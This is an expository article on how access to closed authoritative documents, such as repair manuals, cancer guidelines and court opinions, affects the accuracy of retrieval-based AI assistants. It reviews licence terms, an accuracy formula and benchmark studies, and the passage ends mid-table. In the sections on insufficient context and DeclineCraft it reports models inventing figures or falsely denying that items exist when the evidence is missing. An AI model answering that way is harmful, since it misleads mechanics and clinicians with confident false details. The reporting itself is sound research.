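# Access to authoritative documents and the reliability of AI assistants in car repair, medicine and law

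## What is a grounded assistant, and when is a document closed to it?

A grounded assistant is an AI system that answers questions from documents it looks up, and usually cites, as well as from what it learned in training. Mechanics, doctors and lawyers use such systems to answer questions like how tightly to fasten a bolt, which drug to try next, or whether an old ruling still holds. Each profession has documents that settle such questions, but many of them are closed, meaning that a system cannot freely read, copy or index them. An assistant without the right document must answer from something else or decline to answer. Even with the right document, it must find the right passage and use it correctly. A failure of access, search or use can produce the same wrong answer.

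### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model with no document in front of it answers from model memory, the information stored in its parameters during training. This memory includes nothing after a certain date. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that it can also be incomplete or wrong. When memory fails, the model invents answers, and even when it is right, it cannot point to the passage that supports its answer. A model may correctly describe how to bleed a brake line in general but have no reliable record of the torque figure for a particular caliper in a particular model year.

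Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. It gives the model relevant text when a question arrives, without changing the model itself. The process has seven steps.

1. Collect. The operator gathers a corpus, the collection of documents that the system can search, and converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) keeps headings, timestamps and authorship alongside the text.
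2. Split. Software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks. The simplest cut is a window of fixed length with some overlap. It is fast, but it can break off in mid-thought and so part a warning from the procedure it belongs to.
3. Index. Software builds a searchable record of the chunks. A keyword index matches exact terms. An index of embeddings (lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together) also catches paraphrases. Tang and colleagues consider keyword matching often the safer choice for rare strings such as identifiers, which in a workshop would mean part numbers and fault codes. Many systems keep both.
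4. Search. The system turns the user's question into one or more queries, scores the chunks against them and keeps the best few, sometimes after a second and slower ranking.
5. Insert. Software pastes those chunks into the model's prompt. In the experiments of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the prompt was a one-line instruction to answer from the context, then the five best chunks in document order, then the question.
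6. Answer. The model writes its reply from the prompt, with its memory still at work in the background.
7. Cite. The model attaches a reference to each claim, so that the reader can check it.

The first three steps happen before anyone asks a question. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) calls the search step the primary decision-making component of a RAG system. In professional work, the earlier choice of what to include in the corpus matters at least as much. Newer "agentic" systems let the model choose whether to search, where, and how many times. This helps when the first query was poor, but repeated searches can't find a manual that isn't in the corpus.

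The final answer also doesn't show where the process failed. Tang and colleagues note that an evaluation that scores only final answers does not distinguish evidence the system never retrieved from evidence it retrieved but ignored. When documents are closed, the evidence may also never have been in the corpus. Citations help only partly, because a system that lacks the governing document can still accurately cite a less authoritative one.

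### What makes a document authoritative

An authoritative document is one that practitioners treat as settling a question. Its authority comes from its role in the profession, so a forum post isn't authoritative even if it gives the right torque figure. A mechanic who relied on the post would have little to show an insurer if the repair failed.

In collision repair, the authoritative documents are the vehicle maker's procedures. I-CAR, which trains American collision repairers, calls them "service specifications, not recommendations" in *Always Follow Vehicle Maker Procedures* (2016). FenderBender's *National and state associations endorse OEM procedures as standard of repair* (2019) reports that a group of trade associations took the position that year that any procedure a maker publishes as required or recommended is the standard of repair. "OEM" (original equipment manufacturer) here means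 the carmaker.

Even so, finding the document that governs a given repair can take several steps. I-CAR tells repairers to check the body repair manual for the exact vehicle and the maker's position statements first, then the maker's general procedures if those don't cover the repair, and only then I-CAR's own best practices. In one of its examples, the outer side panel of a 2015 Honda Accord, Honda's instructions for the car give no location for sectioning the panel (cutting out and replacing part of it). But a separate Honda bulletin allows sectioning of outer body panels if the job meets certain guidelines, whereas some other makers forbid it unless a specific procedure exists. An assistant that had the Accord manual but not the bulletin could easily give the wrong answer, even though it was using a genuine Honda document.

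In cancer medicine, the best-known American example is the set of guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres. NCCN's *About Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes them as the "recognized standard" for clinical direction and policy in the field. That is the publisher's own description, but it has outside support. The federal agency that runs Medicare recognised NCCN's companion list of drugs as a mandated reference for coverage decisions, chiefly for uses of cancer drugs that the drug regulator has not approved, so the list affects payment as well as prescribing.

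In law, the court's opinion is the authority on what the court decided, and sometimes only one version of it is official. The U.S. Supreme Court provides electronic versions of its reports from the 1991 term onward on its *Bound Volumes* page, but cautions that only the printed volumes contain the final, official opinions and that print prevails wherever the two differ. The electronic text is sufficient for most questions. In American law, the closed material is more often the editorial layer that publishers add to public law: headnotes, topic indexes and signals that a later court has overruled a case.

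### How a document comes to be closed

Price is the most obvious barrier. Ford sells a subscription that covers its workshop manual, wiring diagrams, diagnostic manual and technical service bulletins back to 1994. I-CAR's *Collision Information Website Access* (2016) explains to repairers how to buy one in seventeen steps, from registration to payment. A software firm can afford a subscription as well as a body shop can, but the contract that comes with it determines what the firm gets for its money.

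ALLDATA, for example, resells carmakers' service information to workshops. Its *Terms & Conditions of Use* (2021) forbids subscribers from copying the data without written permission, whether by spider, robot or manual process. They also may not store any of it in an "information storage and/or retrieval system", and may print or reproduce only "insignificant portions", for non-commercial purposes.

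Copyright closes documents even to organisations that would gladly pass them on. I-CAR runs a help service for repairers, yet it cannot send them makers' procedures, because of copyright law; it can only tell them whether a procedure exists before they pay to look. The rights also come in layers. ALLDATA does not write the procedures it sells. The carmakers hold the copyright and let ALLDATA distribute the material under agreements, as I-CAR's *What Is ALLDATA?* (2016) explains. Another data supplier, MOTOR, licenses vehicle information to the oil brand Mobil for use by Mobil's visitors, and Mobil's *MOTOR Information Systems End User License Agreement* ends with copyright notices for thirteen vehicle brands. A firm that wanted to build on this data might therefore need a good many permissions besides the distributor's. (Copyright law does let people copy some material without permission,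 and how far that helps an AI developer is a question for the courts.)

Technical locks can restrict the use of a document regardless of what the law allows. Some ALLDATA products come with a dongle, a small hardware key that must stay attached to the machine. Milder locks let people read a document but not copy it. The National Fire Protection Association lets anyone read its fire codes online, but the fire chiefs' association (IAFC) warns in *Free Access to NFPA Codes and Standards* that readers can't download or print them. Arneson (2023), answering a question for a university library, adds that the free version requires a personal account, shows only the current edition and has no search within the codes. A student can complete an assignment with this access, but a RAG system needs to copy and search the text, which the free version doesn't allow.

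Finally, the document may never have been published. I-CAR warns that some service parts sold by carmakers have no specific replacement procedure, though some makers publish general instructions that cover the gap. A licence can't help here, and the right answer is that no specific procedure exists. Only a system with the maker's complete library can give that answer with any confidence. If the library is incomplete, an empty search result could also mean that the operator never obtained the procedure.

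### A right to read and a right to index

A document that a person may read can still be closed to the software that person uses. NCCN's *End User License Agreement* lets registered clinicians "access and view" its cancer guidelines to support the diagnosis and treatment of their patients. Unless NCCN agrees otherwise in writing, they may not copy, scrape, digest or process the guidelines, or use them as an input to any AI software. On a plain reading, an oncologist may read a page and treat a patient accordingly, but may not paste that page into a chatbot. A software company certainly may not load the whole set into an index. NCCN waived the rule for a partner in November 2025, when it agreed to put the guidelines into a medical assistant, as reported in The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence Medical AI Platform*.

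Terms of use for car repair data make the same distinction in older language. Visitors to Mobil's site may consult the MOTOR data one vehicle at a time, but may not make any of it part of an "electronic retrieval system". Publishers have a commercial reason to allow lookups and forbid indexing. A mechanic who looks up one car takes away one page, while an index requires copying everything in advance, and whoever holds that copy can answer other people's questions without sending them back to the publisher.

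These restrictions block different steps of the seven in RAG. A ban on scraping blocks collection, and a ban on storage in a retrieval system blocks the index. NCCN's ban on AI input blocks insertion, so it applies even to a firm that keeps no index and fetches each page afresh. NCCN's standard terms also forbid using its material to train AI, so they withhold permission for both training and retrieval. A training licence lets a developer use documents to build a model, while a retrieval licence lets a system search and quote them when it answers.

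A document that people can read for free may still be closed to an assistant. Anyone can read the articles in PubMed Central (PMC), the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers, but the *PMC Copyright Notice* prohibits systematic downloading from the main site and allows robots to use only certain named services. According to the *PMC Open Access Subset* page, not all of the archive's articles are available for text mining. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026), a survey of how lawyers, doctors and patent examiners look for documents, is also free to read online, but its notice bars commercial use and downloading by robots.

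Terms of use occasionally permit machines to do things that people may not. NCCN's *Terms of Use* for one of its journal sites forbid archiving or caching the content, except by public search engines building search indices. It is unclear whether an AI assistant with a search function counts as a public search engine.

A description of a document as "closed" must therefore always specify to whom and for what purpose. Verberne and colleagues observe that people performing the same search task may have different rights to view documents. The same is true of people using an assistant inside a hospital or a law firm, so it may have to answer one employee from a document that it must withhold from another.

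### What access is worth

A small formula separates the part of an assistant's accuracy that depends on access from the parts that do not:

P(correct) = c·r·u + (1 − c·r)·f

Here c is the chance that the corpus holds the governing document, and r is the chance that the system finds it if the corpus holds it. The document therefore reaches the model with probability c·r, and the answer is then right with probability u. Otherwise the model relies on its memory and whatever lesser sources the search returned, and its answer is right with probability f.

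The formula makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that each question has one governing document, which the Accord example contradicts. A document counts as found only if the assistant retrieves sufficient context, meaning text with enough information to answer the question, so opening the right manual at the wrong page is a miss. The formula uses the same fallback accuracy f whether the document was absent or overlooked. It also assumes that new documents do not make old ones harder to find, though in practice a bigger corpus has more near-duplicates, such as the same procedure for the wrong model year. *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study of how models behave with adequate and inadequate passages, graded answers as correct, abstained or hallucinated. The formula counts both abstentions and hallucinations as incorrect, although a mechanic would much rather hear "I don't know"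 than a false torque figure.

Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that r and u are both 0.9 and that new licences raise c from 0.5 to 1. The result depends heavily on f:

| Accuracy without the document (f) | P(correct) at c = 0.5 | P(correct) at c = 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.845 | 0.890 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.860 | 18 |
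| 0.2 | 0.515 | 0.830 | 31.5 |

Subtracting one case from the other gives the general rule that the gain in accuracy equals the rise in c, times r, times (u − f). If the model answers as well without the document as with it, access doesn't improve accuracy, though it may still add a citation that the reader can check. If the model handles the document so badly that u falls below f, access lowers accuracy. Poor search also reduces the gain. With r at 0.3 instead of 0.9, the 31.5-point gain in the last row falls to 10.5 points.

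The gain from opening closed documents depends on f for the questions those documents govern, which can differ greatly from the average f over all questions. In another invented case, half of an assistant's questions depend on public documents, all of them already in the corpus, and its fallback accuracy on those questions is 0.9. The other half depend on closed documents, none of them in the corpus, and its fallback accuracy there is 0.3. Using the average of 0.6 would put the gain from opening the closed documents at 13.5 points. The true gain is 27 points, because every newly opened document serves questions on which fallback accuracy is only 0.3.

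Real assistants probably show the same tendency. Text that robots may not copy is less likely to have reached a model's training data, although some of it surely has, through leaks, quotations and forum posts. Better models will not necessarily close the gap. A strong model can often work out a point of general mechanics or physiology, but an engineer chose each torque value and wire colour, and a model can only guess a choice that was in neither its training data nor the documents it was given. Experiments that supply or withhold the right document can measure u and f for particular kinds of question. Whatever their values, the formula implies that, for a given quality of search and reading, access matters most for questions the model is least able to answer without the document.

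## How much do answers improve when the right document is supplied?

An experimenter can measure what a document contributes by asking the same model the same questions with and without the document. In the accounting formula, f is accuracy without the document and u is accuracy with the right passage in the prompt. If the system has to find the passage itself, the difference between the two scores also depends on c (whether the corpus holds the document) and r (whether the search finds it). Published results range from losses of several percentage points to gains of more than 75 points, mostly because the experimenters asked different kinds of questions.

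### Small gains on medical questions

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from ten medical datasets, first with no documents and then with five retrieved documents in the prompt. The team tried four search methods, from plain keyword matching to a model trained on the search logs of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. It also tried four document collections: 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, passages from 18 medical textbooks, and two sets of questions and answers from the public sites Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic.

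Seven of the datasets call for free-text answers. The team scored these mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. The largest average gain across the seven datasets, for any pairing of model and corpus, was 1.18 points out of 100. Gains on other measures were also typically 1 to 2 points.

On the remaining three datasets, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions, retrieval lowered the average score in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and corpus. The other two gained half a point or less. Mistral 7B, the weakest model, fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%. The choice of corpus made little difference, with Yahoo Answers doing about as well as the textbooks. If the answers had depended on authoritative text, the textbooks should have done much better.

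Retrieval did help noticeably on one dataset, BioASQ, which has 80 questions that experts based on the PubMed literature. With PubMed abstracts as the corpus, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 21.93 to 28.98. This corpus probably included the papers behind the questions.

The gain from retrieval is c·r·(u − f), so it can be small because the corpus lacks the answer (low c), the search misses it (low r), the model uses it badly (low u), or the model did not need it (high f). Nourbakhsh and colleagues think poor use of evidence is the main bottleneck. To check, they ran a smaller test on 100 yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research for which an AI judge had found the retrieved text adequate under every search method. This holds c·r close to 1, leaving only u and f to measure. For Llama 3.1 70B, f was 41% and u was between 54% and 66%, depending on the search method. For Qwen2.5 72B, a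 model of similar size, f was 38% and u was no higher than f. With only 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, but the two models have nearly the same f and their difference in u is too large to be noise alone.

The team then mixed 20 unrelated documents in with the useful ones. Every model scored lower than it had with no documents, whichever search method was used. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 66% to 26% with keyword search. Many scores were below the one third expected from blind guessing, so the unrelated documents must have done more than hide the evidence. This test is harsher than a working system would normally face, since a real search returns passages at least loosely related to the topic. Still, it shows that u depends on what else is in the prompt as well as on the model, which is one reason adding documents to a corpus can make answers worse.

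All five models in these experiments date from 2024, and newer ones may read better. The experiments also do not directly measure whether a model used its evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The exam results fit at least as well with the explanation that the models could already answer most of the questions, so f was high.

### Facts the model already has

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested that explanation by changing only the facts. Their system looks up facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores them as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. They ran it with four OpenAI models of increasing strength, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2.

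The first test gave models access to a public graph of biomedical facts while they answered MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Access to the graph changed no model's score by more than 3.4 points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The search returned something for 82% of the queries, and the returned fact was often correct, but the models had already learned it.

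For the second test, the researchers invented drugs, diseases and symptoms, built a graph of them and wrote four-option questions about them. All four models scored between 21% and 24% without the graph, about what guessing would give, and between 98.7% and 100% with it. The weakest model gained about as much as the strongest, because none of them could have learned the facts in training. A third test mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones in a single graph. Access to the graph raised scores on the invented facts by 68 to 78 points but made no difference on the textbook facts, which every model got right without it.

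In the formula's terms, u was close to f on MedQA, while on the invented facts f was at chance and u was close to 1. The value near 1 overstates how well models would do with a real service manual or guideline, which is harder to use. The researchers built the questions to match single entries in the graph, so the models had little to do but copy. The researchers also work for the company that makes the graph software, but the result does not depend on that product. In a separate test, pasting the source text into the prompt raised accuracy from 20% to 100%, the same increase as with the graph.

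The most useful test for judging closed documents used real facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru took 13 drugs that American regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended, and asked which drug treats a given condition. The models got about 84% right with no documents, although the researchers had expected them to fail. Drug names follow an international system in which parts of the name signal the type of drug, so a model could match many new names to the right condition. The name pivekimab sunirine gives no hint that the drug treats a rare blood cancer, and the models chose correctly in 1 of 12 attempts.

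Therefore, f is low only when the fact was absent from training and the model cannot work it out from the question, the answer options or general knowledge.

### Why exam questions understate the need for documents

Medical exams test what doctors should be able to recall from memory. Textbooks, lecture notes and revision sites repeat that knowledge thousands of times, and a model trained on public text learns it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4, without retrieval, beat the pass mark of the US licensing exam by more than 20 points. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% on MedQA without documents, so supplying them could add at most 7.3 points.

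MedQA's format raises f further. A guess among four options is right one time in four, and a model can often rule out two of them from general knowledge. Each question also describes the patient's case in full, so the model has to apply a principle rather than look up a detail. MedQA dates from 2021, so its answers don't depend on anything that changed after a current model's training ended. Some models may also have seen the questions in training, which would raise f without making them better at answering other medical questions.

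The small gains are still real, because many questions that doctors and patients ask are general, and a strong model may need no document to answer them. But an exam's f should not be applied to questions that a closed document governs. Exams leave out details such as the exact dose adjustment in a footnote to a recent guideline, because candidates are not expected to remember them.

### Questions about one particular document

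Finance is a good field for testing questions that depend on a specific document. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,231 questions about 40 American companies, each with an answer and the page of the company's public filing that proves it. One is about Boeing's cost of goods sold in its 2022 financial year, a figure that can't be worked out from general knowledge of aircraft or accounting.

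The team asked GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, the same sample of 150 questions with different access to evidence each time. They marked the answers by hand.

| What GPT-4-Turbo received | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| Passages from an index of all the filings | 19% | 13% | 67% |
| Passages from an index of the one relevant filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
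| The relevant filing itself, cut short if too long | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The pages that contain the evidence | 85% | 15% | 0% |

In the table, f is 9% (top row) and u is 85% (bottom row). This gap of 76 points is far larger than any in the exam results. The model could not, or would not, recall the contents of the filings even though they are public. The low f partly reflects caution, since the model declined most of the questions instead of guessing.

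The middle rows show the effect of search. In the second row the corpus holds every filing, so c is 1, but accuracy is only 19%. The formula gives an r of about 0.13, so the search delivered what the model needed roughly one time in eight. When the index covered only the right filing, r rose to about 0.54. These estimates are rough because they assume that a failed search has the same effect on accuracy as no search. But they show how an operator could buy access to every document in the field and raise accuracy by only ten points.

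Search was so hard partly because the documents are long. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the filings behind the 150 questions average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Supplying a whole filing avoids the search, but accuracy then depends on the order of the filing and the question. GPT-4-Turbo was right 78% of the time when the filing came first and only 25% of the time when the question came first. Islam and colleagues suspect that the model lost track of the question after so many pages.

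The 2023 scores are out of date. *PRISM* (2025) reran the 150 questions with newer models. GPT-5 answered 146 correctly (97.3%) with the evidence pages in the prompt and 136 (90.7%) with a shared index. The prompts differ from those of 2023 and between the two runs, so small differences mean little, but the change in the shared-index score since 2023 is very large. The new score implies an r of roughly 0.9 for any f between zero and one half. Another newer model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored only 57.3% with the same index and did no better when given the evidence pages, so its problem was using the text, not finding it.

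The 2023 and 2025 results suggest that better systems gain more from access to documents, at least on questions like these. In 2023, adding the filings to the corpus raised accuracy by only 10 points, because the search failed to make use of most of them. If GPT-5's unaided accuracy were also 9%, adding them would now raise accuracy by about 82 points, and if it were as high as 50%, by about 41. GPT-5's unaided accuracy could be on the high side, because the questions and answers have been public since 2023 and later models may have trained on them.

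### Using a revised guideline correctly

Clinical guidelines change, and a model may have learned the old version thoroughly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a test built from changes to guideline recommendations. The researchers started with pairs of earlier and later editions for which they had the full text of both. GPT-5 compared each pair and listed the substantive clinical changes. In a second pass, it checked that both editions supported the recommendations attributed to them and that the difference was more than wording. The 1,709 changes that passed, out of 1,849 candidates, fall into 12 types, such as an added recommendation, a changed dose or a narrower group of eligible patients.

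The test has three evidence conditions:

- In the full-evidence condition, the model receives the clinical topic, the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, and must write the updated recommendation.
- In the prior-only condition, it receives the topic and the old recommendation but nothing from the new guideline, and must say what current guidance recommends.
- In the closed-book condition, it receives only the topic.

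The full-evidence condition measures u, because the researchers supply the passages and the model doesn't have to search for them. The closed-book condition would measure f. The prior-only condition would measure the accuracy of an assistant that has last year's edition but not this year's, a version of f that matters a good deal for closed documents. However, the article's main text gives scores only for the full-evidence condition, so ChronoEvo shows how well models use a new guideline once they have it, but not how much worse they do without it.

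Evaluators marked each answer on three points. An answer recognises the revision if it reflects the direction of the change. It is clinically correct if it is consistent with the current recommendation. It fully incorporates the revision only if it includes every clinically important part. Suppose a new edition restricts a drug to patients over 65 with healthy kidneys. An answer that mentions the age limit but not the kidney requirement recognises the change without fully incorporating it.

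All 14 models did much better at recognising changes than at incorporating them in full. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (a medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
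| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

For the strongest model, u is 0.92 if the user needs an answer that is consistent with the guideline and 0.78 if the user needs one that leaves out nothing important. Larger models in the same family scored higher, but the gap between recognising and incorporating did not shrink by a statistically significant amount, and medical training did not close it.

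Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of Qwen3 4B most closely. When a new recommendation replaced an old one outright, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. When a guideline simply withdrew a recommendation, the model fully incorporated 72.0% of the changes. It had more trouble carrying over longer new recommendations in full, as one would expect, since they contain more conditions. The model clearly kept outdated advice in only 5.9% of answers overall. It did so more often when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when a revision added a new one (3.0%).

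A stronger instruction to prioritize the new evidence over the old cut the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new evidence went from 58.5% to 59.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the incomplete answers therefore follow the new guideline but omit part of it, rather than following the old one.

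Two surgeons checked 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's marks. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient on the second point, passing 57.3% of the same answers. Of the 144 answers the surgeons found incomplete, 61 were also clinically incorrect. The other 83 were consistent with current guidance, which suggests that clinical correctness is the fairer measure of u for most purposes.

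Some features of the design may make the models look worse than they are. The models were told to give a direct and concise recommendation, which encourages omissions. The checking pass also compared each reference answer with the full text of the guideline, while the tested model saw only selected passages. If those passages lacked a condition that appeared elsewhere in the guideline, the model had no way to include it, so some of what counts here as poor use of evidence could be due to insufficient evidence.

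### When the retrieved text falls short

A search often returns text that is on the right subject but does not contain the answer. To sort such cases, *Sufficient Context* defines a passage as sufficient for a question if someone could construct a plausible answer from it. The definition does not depend on whether that answer is true, so a rater can apply it while a system is running, before anyone knows the right answer.

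A page is sufficient only if it supports a definite answer to the question, so a page on the right subject can still fall short. If a manual gives two torque values for a brake caliper, one for each size of brake, the page is sufficient only when the question or the page makes clear which brake the car has. A page from a superseded edition can also be sufficient, because it supports a definite answer even though that answer is out of date. An operator can therefore conclude from sufficiency that the system has found something to answer from, but not that it has found the governing document.

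The researchers had people label whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question in 115 difficult question-passage pairs, then tested whether models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the passage contained the known correct answer agreed 81% of the time. An operator can use such a model to estimate c·r directly by counting how often it rates the retrieved text as sufficient. On one standard set of questions that require several linked facts, the supplied text was sufficient only 44.6% of the time.

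Sorting the answers this way separates u from f within a single experiment. With sufficient text, the larger models usually answered correctly, but when they failed, they generally gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. With insufficient text, they were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Some of these correct answers came from memory, some from luck on yes/no questions, and some from text that supplied one missing piece of information and let the model fill in the rest. The f of a working assistant can be higher than its accuracy with no documents, because less authoritative sources may help even when the governing one is missing.

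The models also declined fewer questions when given retrieved text. The share declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this fall is welcome, since the documents often supplied the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers where they should have declined. A reader may find such an answer more convincing than an unaided guess because it cites a real page on the right topic.

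A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would also withhold the 35% to 62% of answers that were right anyway. *Sufficient Context* proposes a more selective method. A small rating model labels the retrieved text as sufficient or not, and the answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. A simple statistical model, fitted to past answers, combines the two signals to predict whether the answer is wrong. The operator sets a threshold, and the system withholds answers whose predicted risk of error exceeds it.

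The method raised the share of correct answers among those the system gave by 2 to 10%. Adding the sufficiency label to the model's own confidence helped in many cases but not all. It didn't help Gemma 2 27B on the hardest dataset, because the model was wrong so often that its confidence alone already identified most of the errors. Models trained to say "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

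Selective answering does not raise P(correct) in the formula, and usually lowers it a little. In an invented example, an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right. If it uses a threshold to decide which answers to withhold, and withholds 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones, it gives 70 answers, of which 60 are right. Accuracy among the given answers rises from 70% to 86%, but the number of right answers falls from 70 to 60.

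### Declining when the answer is not there

In more recent experiments, researchers make sure that the answer is missing. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the video game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding items. Its corpus is the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. The corpus can answer 700 of the questions, and the other 300 are about things that the wiki documented only later, so c is zero for those 300. The team also checked the models' training dates, where available, and tested whether the models could answer from memory.

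One of the 300 questions is how much protection copper horse armour gives. The correct answer is four points. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text it had been given did not contain the answer, which is what a careful assistant should do. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, made up a figure of eight points. Qwen3 32B asserted that no such item exists and put its protection at zero. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of error premise denial. A workshop assistant with an incomplete library could similarly deny that a repair procedure exists.

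The team tested 27 models on DeclineCraft, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 set-ups. A single round of search raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of them. *Sufficient Context* appears to find the opposite, but its figures cover all questions, including many that the retrieved text had made answerable, whereas DeclineCraft measures abstention only where the answer is missing. The models and prompts also differ. Search may help a model notice what is missing, for example that copper is absent from a list of leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

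More searching undid part of the benefit. When models were allowed up to two more rounds of searching, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 set-ups, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Correct abstention also fell when models were given ten passages instead of five, and when the query was rewritten and the results reranked, probably because more near-miss passages give the model more material to build an answer from. For an operator with gaps in its corpus, the improvements that raise r for documents in the corpus therefore also make the system less likely to abstain when the right document is missing.

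Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out information needed for an answer, as when a driver asks about a part without naming the engine. Models sometimes detected that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. Raising u does not seem to improve abstention.

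Real questions also tend to have several parts. A mechanic may ask for a torque value and a fluid type when the corpus covers only one of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions, where the right response is to answer one part and decline the other. A score that marks each reply as either an answer or a refusal cannot represent a reply that does both.

Even simple abstention scores can be wrong. A refusal is correct only if the corpus does not contain the answer, and testers can miss an answer in a large corpus. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) describes a competition in which 27 systems found relevant passages for a question that the organisers had labelled unanswerable. When a question is mislabelled in this way, a system with better search is more likely to lose marks for answering correctly. DeclineCraft reduces this risk by using dates to separate its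 two sets of questions.

The hardest case is a document that clearly states a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models instructed to decline when the evidence did not support an answer. In one condition, the researchers replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A sufficiency rater would not help either, because the altered passage supports a definite answer and so counts as sufficient.

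For closed documents, wrong substitutes may be a more common danger than finding nothing. An assistant that cannot obtain the current guideline or manual usually finds an old edition, a summary or a forum post, any of which may state a figure without caveats. Abstention methods can reduce the harm from a missing document if the system can detect that it is missing. When the system has retrieved a wrong substitute, it needs either the governing document or a reliable way to tell that the substitute lacks authority.

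## What documents does car repair need, and how do assistants perform without them?

Replacing the windshield of a recent car often means working on its driver-assistance system too, because the forward-facing camera sits behind the glass. The job can require every kind of service information: repair procedures, specifications, wiring diagrams, fault-code charts and service bulletins (notices in which a carmaker corrects or adds to its manuals). Some of this information is common knowledge in the trade, but the rest applies to only one model, or only some versions of it.

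### One windshield, step by step

Tesla publishes its repair procedures for free, so anyone can read the full instructions for replacing a windshield. *Windshield (HW4) (Remove and Replace)* (2026) covers cars with the fourth generation of Tesla's driver-assistance computer. It has 38 steps for removing the old windshield and 39 for installing the new one. The mechanic removes the wipers, trim, mirror and camera, cuts through the adhesive around the glass with a wire, cleans the frame, lays new adhesive and seats the new windshield. An experienced glass fitter could do most of this on an unfamiliar car.

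Other details can only come from Tesla. Four screws hold the camera to its bracket. Each time, the mechanic must replace them with new ones that have the part number Tesla specifies, and tighten them to 1 newton metre (Nm). The two screws on the temperature and humidity sensor can be reused and are tightened to 0.12 Nm. The new windshield comes with one of two makes of camera fan. If the new fan differs from the old one, the mechanic has to unlock the car's gateway (the computer that controls outside access to its systems), connect Tesla's diagnostic software and change a setting. Near the end, the mechanic checks the camera's pitch, the angle at which it points up or down.

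Tesla also keeps changing the page. It added the fan setting in August 2025, and the number of screws and their part number that December. In June 2026 it added warnings that failing to set the drill's clutch to 1 before cutting the glass may cause serious injury. A model whose training ended in early 2025 can't have learned any of these changes in training, yet its answer could look complete.

The page links to more than a dozen other procedures, including the one for the pitch check, so an assistant that retrieved only this page would lack the calibration instructions. The page is also inconsistent about the camera, because its torque table refers to a "triple camera" while the installation steps link to the procedure for a "bi" camera. An assistant has to ask which camera the car has, because it can't look at the car as a mechanic can.

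If a camera stops working, the mechanic needs a different set of documents. Autosphere's *Diagnosing and Repairing a Tesla Model 3* describes a technician who used the car's live data to trace a fault to the camera in the left wing. Water had got in, and corrosion had fused the camera to its connector, so the camera broke when the technician disconnected the wire. The wire was part of the car's front wiring, and the technician had to know where that wiring runs to replace it.

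The table sorts what such jobs need by where the knowledge can come from.

| What the mechanic needs | What general knowledge supplies | What is specific to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Repair procedure | How to cut out bonded glass and lay adhesive | Order of trim removal, single-use screws, fan setting |
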